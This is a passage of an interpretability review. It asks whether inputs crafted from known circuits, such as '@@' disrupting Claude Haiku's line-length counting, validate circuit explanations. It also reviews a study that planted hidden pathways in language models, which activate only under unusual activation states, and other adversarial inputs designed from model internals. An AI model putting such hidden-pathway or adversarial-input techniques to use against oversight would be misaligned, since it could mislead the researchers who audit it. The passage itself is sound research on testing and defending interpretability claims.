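Todd and colleagues got a different result when they deleted the three directions used for training on the helix, which they had found with probes. The deletion had little effect at widths up to 150 and did more damage only on longer lines. A model can therefore depend much more on one set of directions than on another, even when both contain the count. To find out whether `@@` changes the count Llama uses, researchers should read the count from the directions whose removal disrupts line-breaking.

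The researchers also copied the improved helix from the trained model into the original one. If the cleaner helix had caused the better line breaks, this should have reproduced most of the gain. But the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, whether the helix came from the model trained on its shape or from the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

Next, they copied the directions in which the original model and the helix-trained model differed most at layer 5. Copying the top 64 did not reduce the error. Copying the top 1,024, a quarter of the total, reduced it to 9.3 characters, achieving 68% of the improvement from training. In layers 14 to 20, copying only 64 directions reduced the error to about 9.3 characters.

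Training on the helix therefore improved something outside the helix that later layers use, though the study doesn't identify what. The training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed that score.

Testing `@@` on the three versions of Llama would show whether better line-breaking makes a model more or less vulnerable to it, because they share the same original training, including any git diffs, but differ in how well they break lines. `@@` could disrupt the count more if later training made the heads rely more on the newline, or less if it gave the model additional ways to estimate the count.

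The error measure would have to change. A count that restarts at `@@` should delay the predicted newline, but the test passages already have correct line breaks, so only newlines predicted too early can be recorded. The probability the model assigns to a newline at the correct position would capture the delay.

### The role of git diffs

If Haiku learned from git diffs to treat `@@` as a starting point, a model trained on few diffs should respond to `@@` less. A test of this should again compare `@@` with an ordinary pair of characters.

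Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers may not be able to count the diffs in it. They could instead measure how well each model predicts the hunk headers of new diffs, which would roughly indicate how much it had learned about diffs. For the Olmo models, whose developer does publish the training data, they could count the diffs directly.

A comparison between models would still be hard to interpret, because a model that has seen many diffs has probably also seen a lot of other code, which might make it sensitive to delimiters in general.

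To separate these possibilities, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on diffs and another on an equal amount of ordinary source code. If the role of `@@` in diffs causes the illusion, the copy trained on diffs should become more sensitive to `@@` in prose, but not to `}}`. A negative result would be less informative, because brief fine-tuning might not change the heads that do the counting.

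### Public tools for a test

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study Haiku's attention heads, and its public demo covers every head in Gemma 3 1B. The Gemma 3 models that Sinii and Balagansky tested predicted 64% to 75% of newlines, so this family is a reasonable place to start testing for the mistake.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers the same tool for many other models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The attention data come from a version of the Pile and can be downloaded. Researchers could search them for heads that attend from one newline to the previous one, then check whether any of them also attend to `@@`.

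These data may not include rare behavior, so the absence of `@@` would not rule a head out. The public release of HeadVis also doesn't let users enter their own text, so researchers would need to run the model with their own code to insert `@@` into wrapped prose. They could adapt the published code for the T-Tech or Llama experiments, which already produces wrapped passages.

Gurnee and colleagues also shared attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. The features in these graphs come from transcoders, which are simplified substitutes for a model's MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that transcoder features vary more between training runs when they don't closely match a single neuron in the original model. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, almost all active features are this less stable kind. Anyone using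 an early-layer counting feature from the public graphs to predict the effect of `@@` would therefore need to check it against the model's own activations first.

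## Failures predicted from other circuits

Before anyone tried `@@` on Haiku, researchers had used their knowledge of other networks to design inputs that would mislead those networks. Such work is uncommon. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability research often tries to predict the effect of altering a particular mechanism, but rarely how a model will respond to new inputs.

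### Choosing between two names

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small almost always prefers "Mary" to "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this choice to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In simplified form, it has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first one and record that the name has occurred before.
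2. At the end of the prompt, other heads pick up this record and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. The last group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

These steps work because only one name occurs twice. If "Mary" also occurred twice, the circuit might steer attention away from both names, and the model should choose "John" more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names are introduced and before John gives something away. The added sentence doesn't change the right answer, which is "Mary".

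An extra sentence might confuse the model no matter who the sentence was about, so as a control the researchers used the same templates but made the extra sentence about John.

| Prompt | Average log odds of the right name over the wrong one | Probability of the right name | Prompts where the wrong name was more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra sentence | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
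| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

A log odds of 3.55 means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. At 1.23, it is only 3.4 times as likely. The second "Mary" lowered the odds of the right name, but the right name was still more likely than the wrong one in more than three-quarters of the altered prompts.

The control isn't neutral, because a third "John" should make the circuit less likely to predict that name and so perform slightly better than usual, which it did. A sentence that named nobody would have better isolated the effect of extra text, but the gap between 0.7% and 23.4% is too large for this to matter much.

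The researchers could not fully explain the errors. The heads in step 2 normally attend to the second "John", but in the altered prompts they also attended to the second "Mary". The analysis didn't cover this pattern because none of the prompts used to work out the circuit repeated both names. The failure probably depends on the extra attention to "Mary". If these heads had attended only to the second "John", they would have had no obvious way to pick up the record that "Mary" had occurred before.

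The short description of the circuit, "avoid the repeated name", therefore led to the right prediction even though the detailed description lacked a step. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the opposite can also happen. A simplified version of a model can match the original closely on its training data and still behave differently on other kinds of data.

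Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have found these inputs without the circuit, given enough effort. Anyone who guessed that the model looks for the name mentioned only once might have tried the same sentence. `@@` is a less obvious string to try in a paragraph about chemistry, but the later sweep of 180 strings would have found it without any knowledge of Haiku's attention heads.

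In another study of GPT-2 small, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found the model's errors first and then explained them. They gave the model three words and the first two letters of their acronym, such as "Chief Executive Officer (CE", and examined how it predicts the last letter. The prediction depended mostly on three attention heads, which apparently attend to the third word and copy its initial.

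The researchers then ran an automatic search that changed the third word until the model got the letter wrong. Words beginning with A or S were several times more common among the resulting 1,000 errors than in the original data. One of the three heads was mostly responsible, as it tended to promote Q instead. Knowing the circuit helped the researchers locate the fault, but nothing about copying initials gave them reason to expect that A would turn into Q.

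### Mistaking repetition for the start of a text

Researchers have known since 2023 that certain language models, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually drift into unrelated text, sometimes memorized from their training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to attention sinks. Haiku's counting heads use the previous newline as a sink, but in many language models the main sink is the first token of the whole text.

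The sink forms in two stages. The first attention layer marks the opening token. One or two neurons in an early MLP then respond to the mark by making that token's vector very large, and heads in later layers attend to it strongly.

In LLaMA-2, the first layer identifies the opening token indirectly. Its heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The opening token has nothing before it, so a head there can attend only to that token. The layer therefore detects a token that stands alone, which is normally the first token.

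A long run of one token can look the same. A head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each token:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1.

If every token is identical, every v is the same, and the average equals v regardless of the number of tokens. Different text before the run changes the average, but its influence shrinks as the run gets longer. If 10 earlier tokens and 90 copies all receive equal attention, the earlier text gets 10% of the attention. With 990 copies, it gets 1%. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the run grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the same token alone.

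The hypothetical one-head counter described earlier avoids this problem because its spare attention goes to the newline, so its output can grow with each extra token.

Yona and colleagues checked that repeated tokens and opening tokens depend on the same neurons by switching those neurons off in three generations of LLaMA and in a Mistral model. The vectors of both kinds of token shrank.

This explains a failure that people already knew about, and a closer look at LLaMA-2 predicted a new one. In that model, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens. A head that can't distinguish the tokens in its own group should treat a mixture of them as an opening token, even if no token repeats. The researchers tried such mixtures and found the expected internal error. In two examples, each with two tokens, the second token's vector was 90% and 75% as large as the first's. Normally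 only the opening token's vector is that large. A filter that checks only for repeated words would miss these inputs.

Yona and colleagues compared the mixtures with ordinary text. Pairs of tokens from different groups would have been a better control, because they would show whether being in the same group matters. The researchers also didn't measure how often the mixtures cause errors in a model's output, so the evidence for this prediction comes mostly from the model's internals.

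They did test a correction, which holds the responsible neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. In their examples, the corrected model kept repeating the word as instructed. The correction had little effect on other abilities. Across three models, scores on five benchmarks changed by −1.8 to +1.0 percentage points. The authors call the changes negligible, although the Mistral model lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five.

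The researchers don't know why repeating certain tokens doesn't create a sink in LLaMA-2, or how a false sink leads a model to produce memorized text. They found the same kind of neurons in several models, but the way the first layer identifies an opening token was specific to LLaMA-2.

### Checking balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. Researchers trained a small transformer (three layers of two heads each) to recognize balanced strings of up to 40 brackets. Its method resembles Haiku's character counting, because an early head combines small contributions from many tokens into a running measurement.

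At an opening bracket, this head attends roughly evenly to that bracket and all those after it. It copies a vector v from each opening bracket and −v from each closing one. If a fraction p of these brackets are opening ones, the output is

pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v.

The result is zero when there are equal numbers of the two kinds, and its sign shows which kind is more common. Later parts of the model use this measurement for two tests:

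- **Equal numbers:** over the whole string, p must be exactly 0.5.
- **Correct order:** from any bracket to the end of the string, p must never be more than 0.5.

A balanced string has to pass both.

| String | Equal numbers | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Pass | Pass |
| `()))` | Fail | Pass |
| `())(()` | Pass | Fail |
| `(()(()` | Fail | Fail |

Two heads in the last layer carry the results, roughly one for each test. A course page, arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, plots the contributions of these heads for 3,604 strings and notes that their roles overlap. An input meant to fool the classifier through one test should therefore fail only that test. Any string with too many opening brackets fails both, so if one head didn't detect the problem, the other still could.

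The formula suggests that the equal-numbers test is most likely to fail on a long string with a single wrong bracket. Changing one opening bracket to a closing one in a balanced string of 4 brackets lowers p from 0.5 to 0.25, and the output becomes −0.5v. In a string of 40, the same change lowers p only to 0.475, and the output becomes −0.05v.

The correct-order test has a different weakness, because the early head also gives some attention to the brackets before its position. Suppose a string of 40 brackets has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but ends with `(()`. Two of the last three brackets are opening ones, so p is 0.67 and the string is unbalanced. If half the head's attention went to the earlier brackets, the measurement would fall to 0.58. If 90% did, it would fall to 0.504, barely above the limit.

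This kind of leakage affects the real classifier. A string that ends with an opening bracket can't be balanced, but the head for the correct-order test often gave no clear sign of a problem. In many of these strings, most of the earlier brackets were closing ones, so the equal-numbers test could still catch them. That test couldn't catch a string with a fault near the end but equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

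These calculations identify inputs that might cause failures, but they are not test results. The classifier was right on 99.99% of random strings. Its training data also included deliberately difficult strings, on which it was less accurate, but the analysis covered only random ones. The course page lists adversarial examples as an optional exercise and gives no results.

Testing a prediction about the bracket classifier exposed a mistake in the account of how it works. If the first of the two heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, it should miss the fault in `)(()()`, which has three of each. But the head signaled that such strings were unbalanced, because it also checks whether the first bracket is an opening one.

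A string designed to exploit leaking attention in one bracket classifier could have no effect on another with the same accuracy. *(Un)interpretability of Transformers* (2023) reports that ordinary training on a bracket task can produce very different solutions. It also proves that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random in a network that still does the task.

*Failure by Interference* (2025) examines why general-purpose language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters still make mistakes with brackets. Many of their heads and neurons make separate predictions, and errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. A researcher who had mapped only the reliable components could not predict those errors. The same could be true of Haiku, whose counting heads only partly determine whether it predicts a newline.

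### Adding a baseball to a whale

The idea of using a network's internals to design a misleading input came earlier in computer vision. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They collected activations from a million images, grouped similar ones and generated a picture to represent each group. The atlas shows what the network detects and which categories each detection supports. It is less specific than a circuit because it doesn't describe how one step leads to the next.

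The researchers compared the groups that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", and one of the shark groups looked like both a shark's mouth and a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for white teeth against pink gums and for red stitching on white leather. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark.

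Adding a small baseball did change the top answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". In a similar comparison, the detector for steam locomotives also seemed to respond to divers' air tanks. The researchers used this to design a patch that changed the answer from "snorkel" to "scuba diver".

A patch of noodles was less effective at changing the label from "frying pan" to "wok". Carter and colleagues suspect that the training data had more noodles in woks than in frying pans. The model would then have learned to associate noodles with woks, which wouldn't require one detector to serve two purposes.

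The researchers then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training images from the relevant category. The patches changed the classification of about 2 in 5 images to the intended category. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best of four corners and the best size for each image. A patch might also work by covering part of the whale, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise. For the higher success rate, a fair comparison would give the noise patch the same choice of corner and size.

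Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison between categories produced a working patch, and that patches made by computer search are far more reliable. They also measured only the final classification, not whether the baseball activated the suspected detector, so their explanation for the change depends on the atlas.

Researchers later combined this approach with automatic search. In *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), a computer-generated patch that looked like an owl, placed near a pair of jeans, made a network classify the image as a loggerhead turtle with 93% confidence. The researchers used such patches to design attacks that pasted one natural image into another.

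Two inputs can activate the same detector without really resembling each other. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attack can exploit the interference between overlapping features.

The attention heads that respond to both newlines and `@@` may have learned to use `@@` because it marks a useful starting point in diffs, or its key may just happen to overlap with the newline's. Either could cause the same missed line break, but only the learned use would fit the definition of an illusion given earlier.

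### How these cases compare with `@@`

The table leaves out the bracket classifier because its predicted weaknesses have no reported test.

| Case | Was the failure predicted? | Was there a matched control? | Did researchers observe the internal step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both names repeated | Yes | Yes, an extra sentence about the other name | Partly: they saw the attention change but had not expected all of it |
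| Repeated tokens | The original failure was known; the extension to mixtures was predicted | No, only ordinary text | Yes, the enlarged vectors and the neurons responsible |
| Image patches | Yes | Yes, a patch of random noise | No |
| `@@` in prose | Yes | Yes, other strings in the same positions | Partly: they saw attention shift but reported no reading of the count |

A successful prediction is more impressive if the researchers made few unsuccessful ones. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons produced nothing useful, but not how many patches they tried before choosing ten. Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether they wrongly predicted that any other string would distract the counting heads. Without this information, the reliability of either method is hard to judge.

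The `@@` experiment has the widest range of comparison strings of any case here, but its line-breaking result comes from a single prompt. Unlike the experiments on names and images, it has no error rate over many examples. It also lacks a test like the one in the study of repeated tokens, where the model's behavior recovered after the suspected internal step was reversed.

None of the accounts predicted how often the failure would occur. If the name circuit had suppressed both names equally, and nothing else had favored either one, the model would have been wrong about half the time instead of 23.4% of the time. Knowing that a detector responds to both baseballs and sharks isn't enough to predict success on 2 images in 5. The size of an effect depends on everything else in the network that supports the right answer, and these accounts mostly leave that out. The account of Haiku's counting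 heads likewise gave the researchers a reason to expect that `@@` would make a newline less likely, but no estimate of how much.

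## What a predicted failure proves about a claimed circuit

The argument from `@@` to Haiku's counting circuit has four steps:

1. The heads that measure a line start from the newline before it.
2. `@@` draws these heads away from the newline.
3. When the heads attend elsewhere, Haiku misjudges a length and misses the line break.
4. Haiku does become much less likely to break the line.

The first three steps describe the mechanism and lead to a prediction, and the fourth is what happened. That result doesn't prove the description is correct, because some other property of `@@` could make Haiku miss the line break even if the first or third step were false.

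### The evidence for each step

The evidence for the first step comes from attention patterns and weights that Gurnee and colleagues studied in ordinary prose. Neither this evidence nor the ablation results show how much the final decision depends on any one head, because many heads compute the count together.

The second step has the best support, because the researchers saw attention shift both in git diffs and in the altered aluminum prompt. It is also the only result they explicitly describe as predicted. They present the effect on the newline as the answer to an open question about what would happen if `@@` appeared outside a diff.

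The third step is the weakest. It claims that distraction changes Haiku's estimate of a length, and that a changed estimate removes the newline. Patching supports the second claim, since substituting a different count changes the prediction, but no published measurement supports the first.

The third step also leaves open whether the count will be too low or too high. As the earlier calculations showed, distracted heads could cause either error, and a count that was slightly too high would make a newline more likely. The researchers could have explained either a rise or a fall in the newline's probability, so their account was harder to refute than one that predicted a fall.

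The fourth step is a direct observation, but for line-breaking it comes from a single prompt.

### Why an unlikely prediction counts for more

A result favors one explanation over another if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the account is right) / P(result if the rival is right).

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the account of the counting heads gives a 90% chance that `@@` will substantially disrupt the newline prediction. The rival explanation is luck: the account says nothing useful about which strings will work, so choosing `@@` was like drawing one of the 180 test strings at random. Seven of those strings, or about 4%, were disruptive. The ratio is

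0.90 / (7/180) ≈ 23.

The result therefore favors the account over luck by about 23 to 1. Someone who had given the account a 20% chance and luck 80% would now give the account about 85%.

A safer prediction would have provided much weaker evidence. Suppose the researchers had predicted only that `@@` would lower the newline's probability at all. This might have a 95% chance of success if the account is right, but almost any odd string has some effect, so it might also have an 80% chance of succeeding by luck. The ratio would be about 1.2 to 1, so success would barely support the account.

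The 90% is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because at 50% the ratio would still be 13 to 1. The probability under the rival explanation matters more, because it can vary from a few percent to nearly 100%.

If `@@` had caused no substantial disruption, the same numbers would have counted against the account by nearly 10 to 1. That ratio is probably too high, because networks often have backups. The name circuit in GPT-2, for example, includes heads that take over copying names when researchers disable the main ones. If Haiku has similar backups for counting, an accurate account could still have predicted a disruption that didn't occur.

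The calculation also assumes the researchers tried only one string. If they had tried ten and reported the best, luck alone would have produced at least one disruptive string about a third of the time, and the ratio would have fallen to about 3 to 1. Nothing suggests they did this, but they don't say how many strings they tried before the systematic test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply similar ideas from the philosophy of science to research on neural networks. They distinguish an explanation's fit to the data its inventors already had from its success on new data. They also separate new data that researchers might have come across anyway from data they would collect only to test the explanation. A paragraph about gallium with `@@` in it is data of the second kind.

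They also argue that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its supporters can't easily adjust it to fit a contrary result. The account of the counting heads meets this standard less well because it doesn't specify the direction of the error. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that researchers should set numerical pass marks before they analyze a circuit, so that they can't quietly weaken a claim that fails. For `@@`, the pass mark might have been lowering the odds of a newline at least twice as much as the median string does. Gurnee and colleagues report no such pass mark.

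### Code symbols, odd text and changed tokens

The ratio of 23 to 1 applies only to luck. Other explanations make the disruption much less surprising, and the ratio shrinks accordingly.

The most serious alternative explanation is that `@@` makes Haiku predict code. Wrapped prose can break between almost any two words, but a line of code usually ends where a statement does. If `@@` made the passage look partly like code, a newline after "called" would become less likely even with a perfect character count.

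Under this rival, the chance that `@@` is disruptive is roughly the share of code symbols that are disruptive. The paper doesn't give the number of code symbols among the 180 strings, but suppose that six of the seven disruptive strings count as code symbols. If there were 30 code symbols in all, the share would be 20% and the ratio would fall to 4.5 to 1. If there were only 12, the share would be 50% and the ratio would be 1.8 to 1. A version of the rival that treated diff markers as especially strong signs of code could make the disruption as probable as the counting account does, and the result would then favor neither.

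The observed shift in attention fits both explanations. The heads already attended to `@@` in diffs, so they might well attend to it in prose even if this doesn't affect the line break, as the rival explanation holds.

The rival explanation has to account for a large effect. Suppose Haiku gives a newline after "called" a probability of 0.79 if it treats the text as prose and 0.05 if it treats it as code. For the newline's probability to fall below 0.5, Haiku would have to give the code interpretation a weight of about 40% because of one or two markers in an otherwise normal paragraph. Researchers could check this by testing whether `@@` also makes typical code tokens more likely.

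The multiple-choice test is also evidence against the rival explanation. An expectation of code doesn't explain why Haiku would call a text shorter when it contains `@@`, or why this would depend on how much text follows the marker. If the line-breaking result favored the counting account by only 1.8 to 1, and the pattern of choices favored it by 4 to 1 (again an invented figure), multiplying the ratios would give about 7 to 1 in its favor, assuming the results are independent.

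Tokenization could also cause the failure, since an inserted string may add a token or change how the tokenizer splits the adjacent word. An extra token in the last line could raise the character count and make a newline more likely, which is the wrong direction to explain the failure. In an earlier line, it would make the line width seem larger and a newline less likely.

If an extra token caused the missed line break in this way, the result would still support the claim that Haiku measures lines by adding up tokens, but not the claim that `@@` works by drawing attention away from the newline.

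The test of 180 strings rules out some of these rivals but not others:

| Rival explanation | Does the test rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Any odd text disrupts the newline this much | Yes, because most strings had only a moderate effect |
| Inserting two characters at these positions is enough | Yes, because every string had the same length and positions |
| Code symbols make Haiku expect code | No, and most of the disruptive strings do look like code |
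| The string changes the number of tokens | Not without knowing how the tokenizer divides each string |

To test the code explanation, researchers need a better control string. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a general standard that a control should match the real test in every relevant way that the design allows, but lack the one property that the claim is about. Only the amount by which the test's effect exceeds the control's counts as evidence.

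Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how much a looser control can miss. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this sentence made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether a model's later explanation of its answer still drew on the expert's opinion.

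In the most promising case, a direction in the model's activations predicted, with an R² of about 0.95, which answer the expert had named. Editing the activations along this direction changed what the model was likely to write next more than editing along a similar random direction did. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, and it produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the apparent evidence therefore came from the fitting procedure.

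For `@@`, an ordinary pair of letters is like the random direction, because it controls for odd text but not for looking like code. The equivalent of the scrambled labels would be a string that has the same number of tokens and is just as common in code, but that the counting heads don't attend to. If that string disrupted the newline prediction as much as `@@` does, the result would not support the distraction account.

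A failed control wouldn't refute the account. Eftekharizadeh argues that it means only that the claim is "not established", since the effect could exist in a form that the test can't detect.

### How illusions compare with ablation and patching

With ablation and patching, researchers can change a single quantity, such as the model's character count, without changing the text. But this can create a combination of activations that no text would produce, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works.

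*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all of a model's normal activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. A researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of one normal activation, (r, 0), with the vertical coordinate of another, (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies outside the circle, about 41% further from the origin than the furthest normal activation.

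Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of changing a model's activations push them outside their normal range. One of these methods adds the difference between two averages, which is how the Haiku researchers changed the character count. Leaving the normal range can be harmless if the unusual part of the activations doesn't affect later layers. But if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text, the patch can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

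In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when a patch pushed the model into an unusual state. They then ran about 1.4 million patches and looked for those that succeeded only because of a planted pathway.

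Measuring how far a patched activation was from normal ones did not reliably identify these false successes. In a task where the models chose between "he" and "she", the false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the real successes were. The risk of a false success was greatest when an automated search chose the direction that best produced the expected answer. In the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mostly on the planted pathways when those pathways were of the more easily visible kinds.

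The problem seems rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, no more than 0.8% of successful patches relied on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of restricted search on one task. This check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range.

This risk is probably lower for the patches in Haiku, because the researchers used fixed averages and didn't search for a direction that would change the newline. But an activation patched to represent a count of 20 still contains other traces of a line with 42 characters. Nobody has reported checking how Haiku's later layers respond to this mismatch.

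Inserting `@@` avoids the problem because Haiku still computes all its activations from text in the usual way, so any unusual pathway it activates is one that text can activate. But an inserted string changes many things at once, including the tokens, the heads' attention, the apparent type of document and perhaps the predicted next word.

Patching and `@@` therefore have different weaknesses, and evidence from both is more convincing than twice as much from either. An unnatural state could explain only the patching result, while an expectation of code could explain only the `@@` result, since patching left the text unchanged. Neither result shows that `@@` changes the count. The experiment described earlier, in which researchers restore the heads' original attention, would test this.

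Both methods also depend on assumptions that researchers rarely spell out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for patching:

- The circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behavior.
- The patch doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- The measured output reflects the property that the claim is about.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers, mainly from their abstracts, and found no such section in those either. Lin and Liu chose the first ten deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is across the field.

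The argument about `@@` rests on similar assumptions. One is that distraction is the only important way in which `@@` affects the newline, which is false if the code explanation is right. Another is that the newline's probability reflects Haiku's estimate of length, although it also depends on the predicted word. Gurnee and colleagues don't state these assumptions, but they list several things they did not study, including how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count.

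### Circuits that reproduce successes but not errors

A predicted failure is an error that researchers choose to look for. A model also makes errors that nobody was looking for, and an account of its mechanism should explain those too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing circuits explain such errors.

Their main example was the task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names, such as Mary and John. They kept the components in a proposed circuit and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. They then compared the circuit's answers with the full model's, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

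| Circuit | Same answer when the model was right | Same answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original 26 heads, found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, an automatic method | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, an automatic method | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, an automatic method | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names are possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the correct name. The circuits were in effect better at the task than the model they were supposed to explain.

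A claimed circuit can have a high overall agreement score without reproducing any of the model's errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a "circuit" that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain why a circuit reproduces a smaller share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for a circuit in a Gemma model using examples from a set of difficult science questions, and the model got 38% of those examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

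Some of the gap arises because a model often chooses its wrong answers by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, the gap shrank in several of the tests with science questions, but it remained for every circuit in the task with two names.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as well as its right answers. In a task about documenting Python functions, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers.

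Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the original name circuit. They searched for attention heads it had left out and added 63 pairs of a head and a prompt position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the repaired circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

The extra heads did more than enlarge the circuit, since random additions with the same structure reproduced only 17% to 41% of the errors. They also did more than make the circuit favor the wrong name in general. When Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bias toward that name to the original circuit, it reproduced 20.4% of the errors.

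The repaired circuit also revealed a cause of the errors that the original account had missed. The object one person gives the other, such as a bone, should not affect which name is right. But when the researchers replaced the information about the object with information about a snack, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Much of this effect passed through heads that were already in the original circuit but had been receiving information that the account left out.

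An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), had found signs of the same problem by looking for the prompts on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. It measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the name circuit, the average over a million combinations of prompts was 5.15, but the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts.

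A circuit for predicting the end year of an event, such as a war, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. Large mismatches therefore occur in only some circuits, and researchers can find out which ones.

Nobody has reported a test like this for line-breaking in Haiku. Researchers would keep only the counting heads, line-width heads, boundary heads and later features, replace the rest with averages, and check whether the reduced model misses the line break when `@@` is present. So far they have inferred that failure by reasoning about the circuit, without running it.

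The reduced model should also make the same mistakes as Haiku on ordinary wrapped prose. This would be a harder test because the account leaves out the MLPs' contribution to the count and doesn't explain how Haiku handles words made of several tokens, so it probably doesn't cover the causes of some of Haiku's errors. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answers for different reasons.

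### A causal role for a part, but not a complete circuit

The name circuit's discoverers correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors, and the rate of wrong answers rose to 23.4%. But the same 26 heads reproduce only about 15% of the errors that GPT-2 small makes on ordinary prompts. A circuit can therefore pass a demanding test of one prediction and still leave out most of what causes the model's mistakes.

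A predicted failure tests only the part of the account that produces the prediction. For `@@`, that part is the claim that the counting and line-width heads use the newline as a starting point. If a well-matched control ruled out the code explanation, the missed line break would be good evidence that this use of the newline helps cause correct line breaks. It would provide almost no evidence about the boundary heads' different offsets, or about how Haiku compares the remaining space with the next word, because the prediction would have been the same if those parts of the account were wrong.

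A predicted failure can't establish that no other components contribute. Other heads might also count characters but be unaffected by `@@`, which would make the effect smaller without removing it. Since the account didn't predict the size of the effect, a smaller effect would not have revealed those other heads.

There may be no single correct circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every possible explanation of how they work. In every case, several circuits reproduced the network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Errors are useful here because circuits that predict the same correct answers may predict different errors. If the model fails in a way that only one candidate circuit predicts, that is a reason to prefer that circuit.

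No number of successful predictions can guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) makes this point about the simplified networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model and make its features readable. For one such network in GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could change about 9 of the 20 most active features in an average layer. Finding one such input shows that the features can change at least this much, but only a mathematical proof that covers a whole set of inputs can rule out a larger change within that set.

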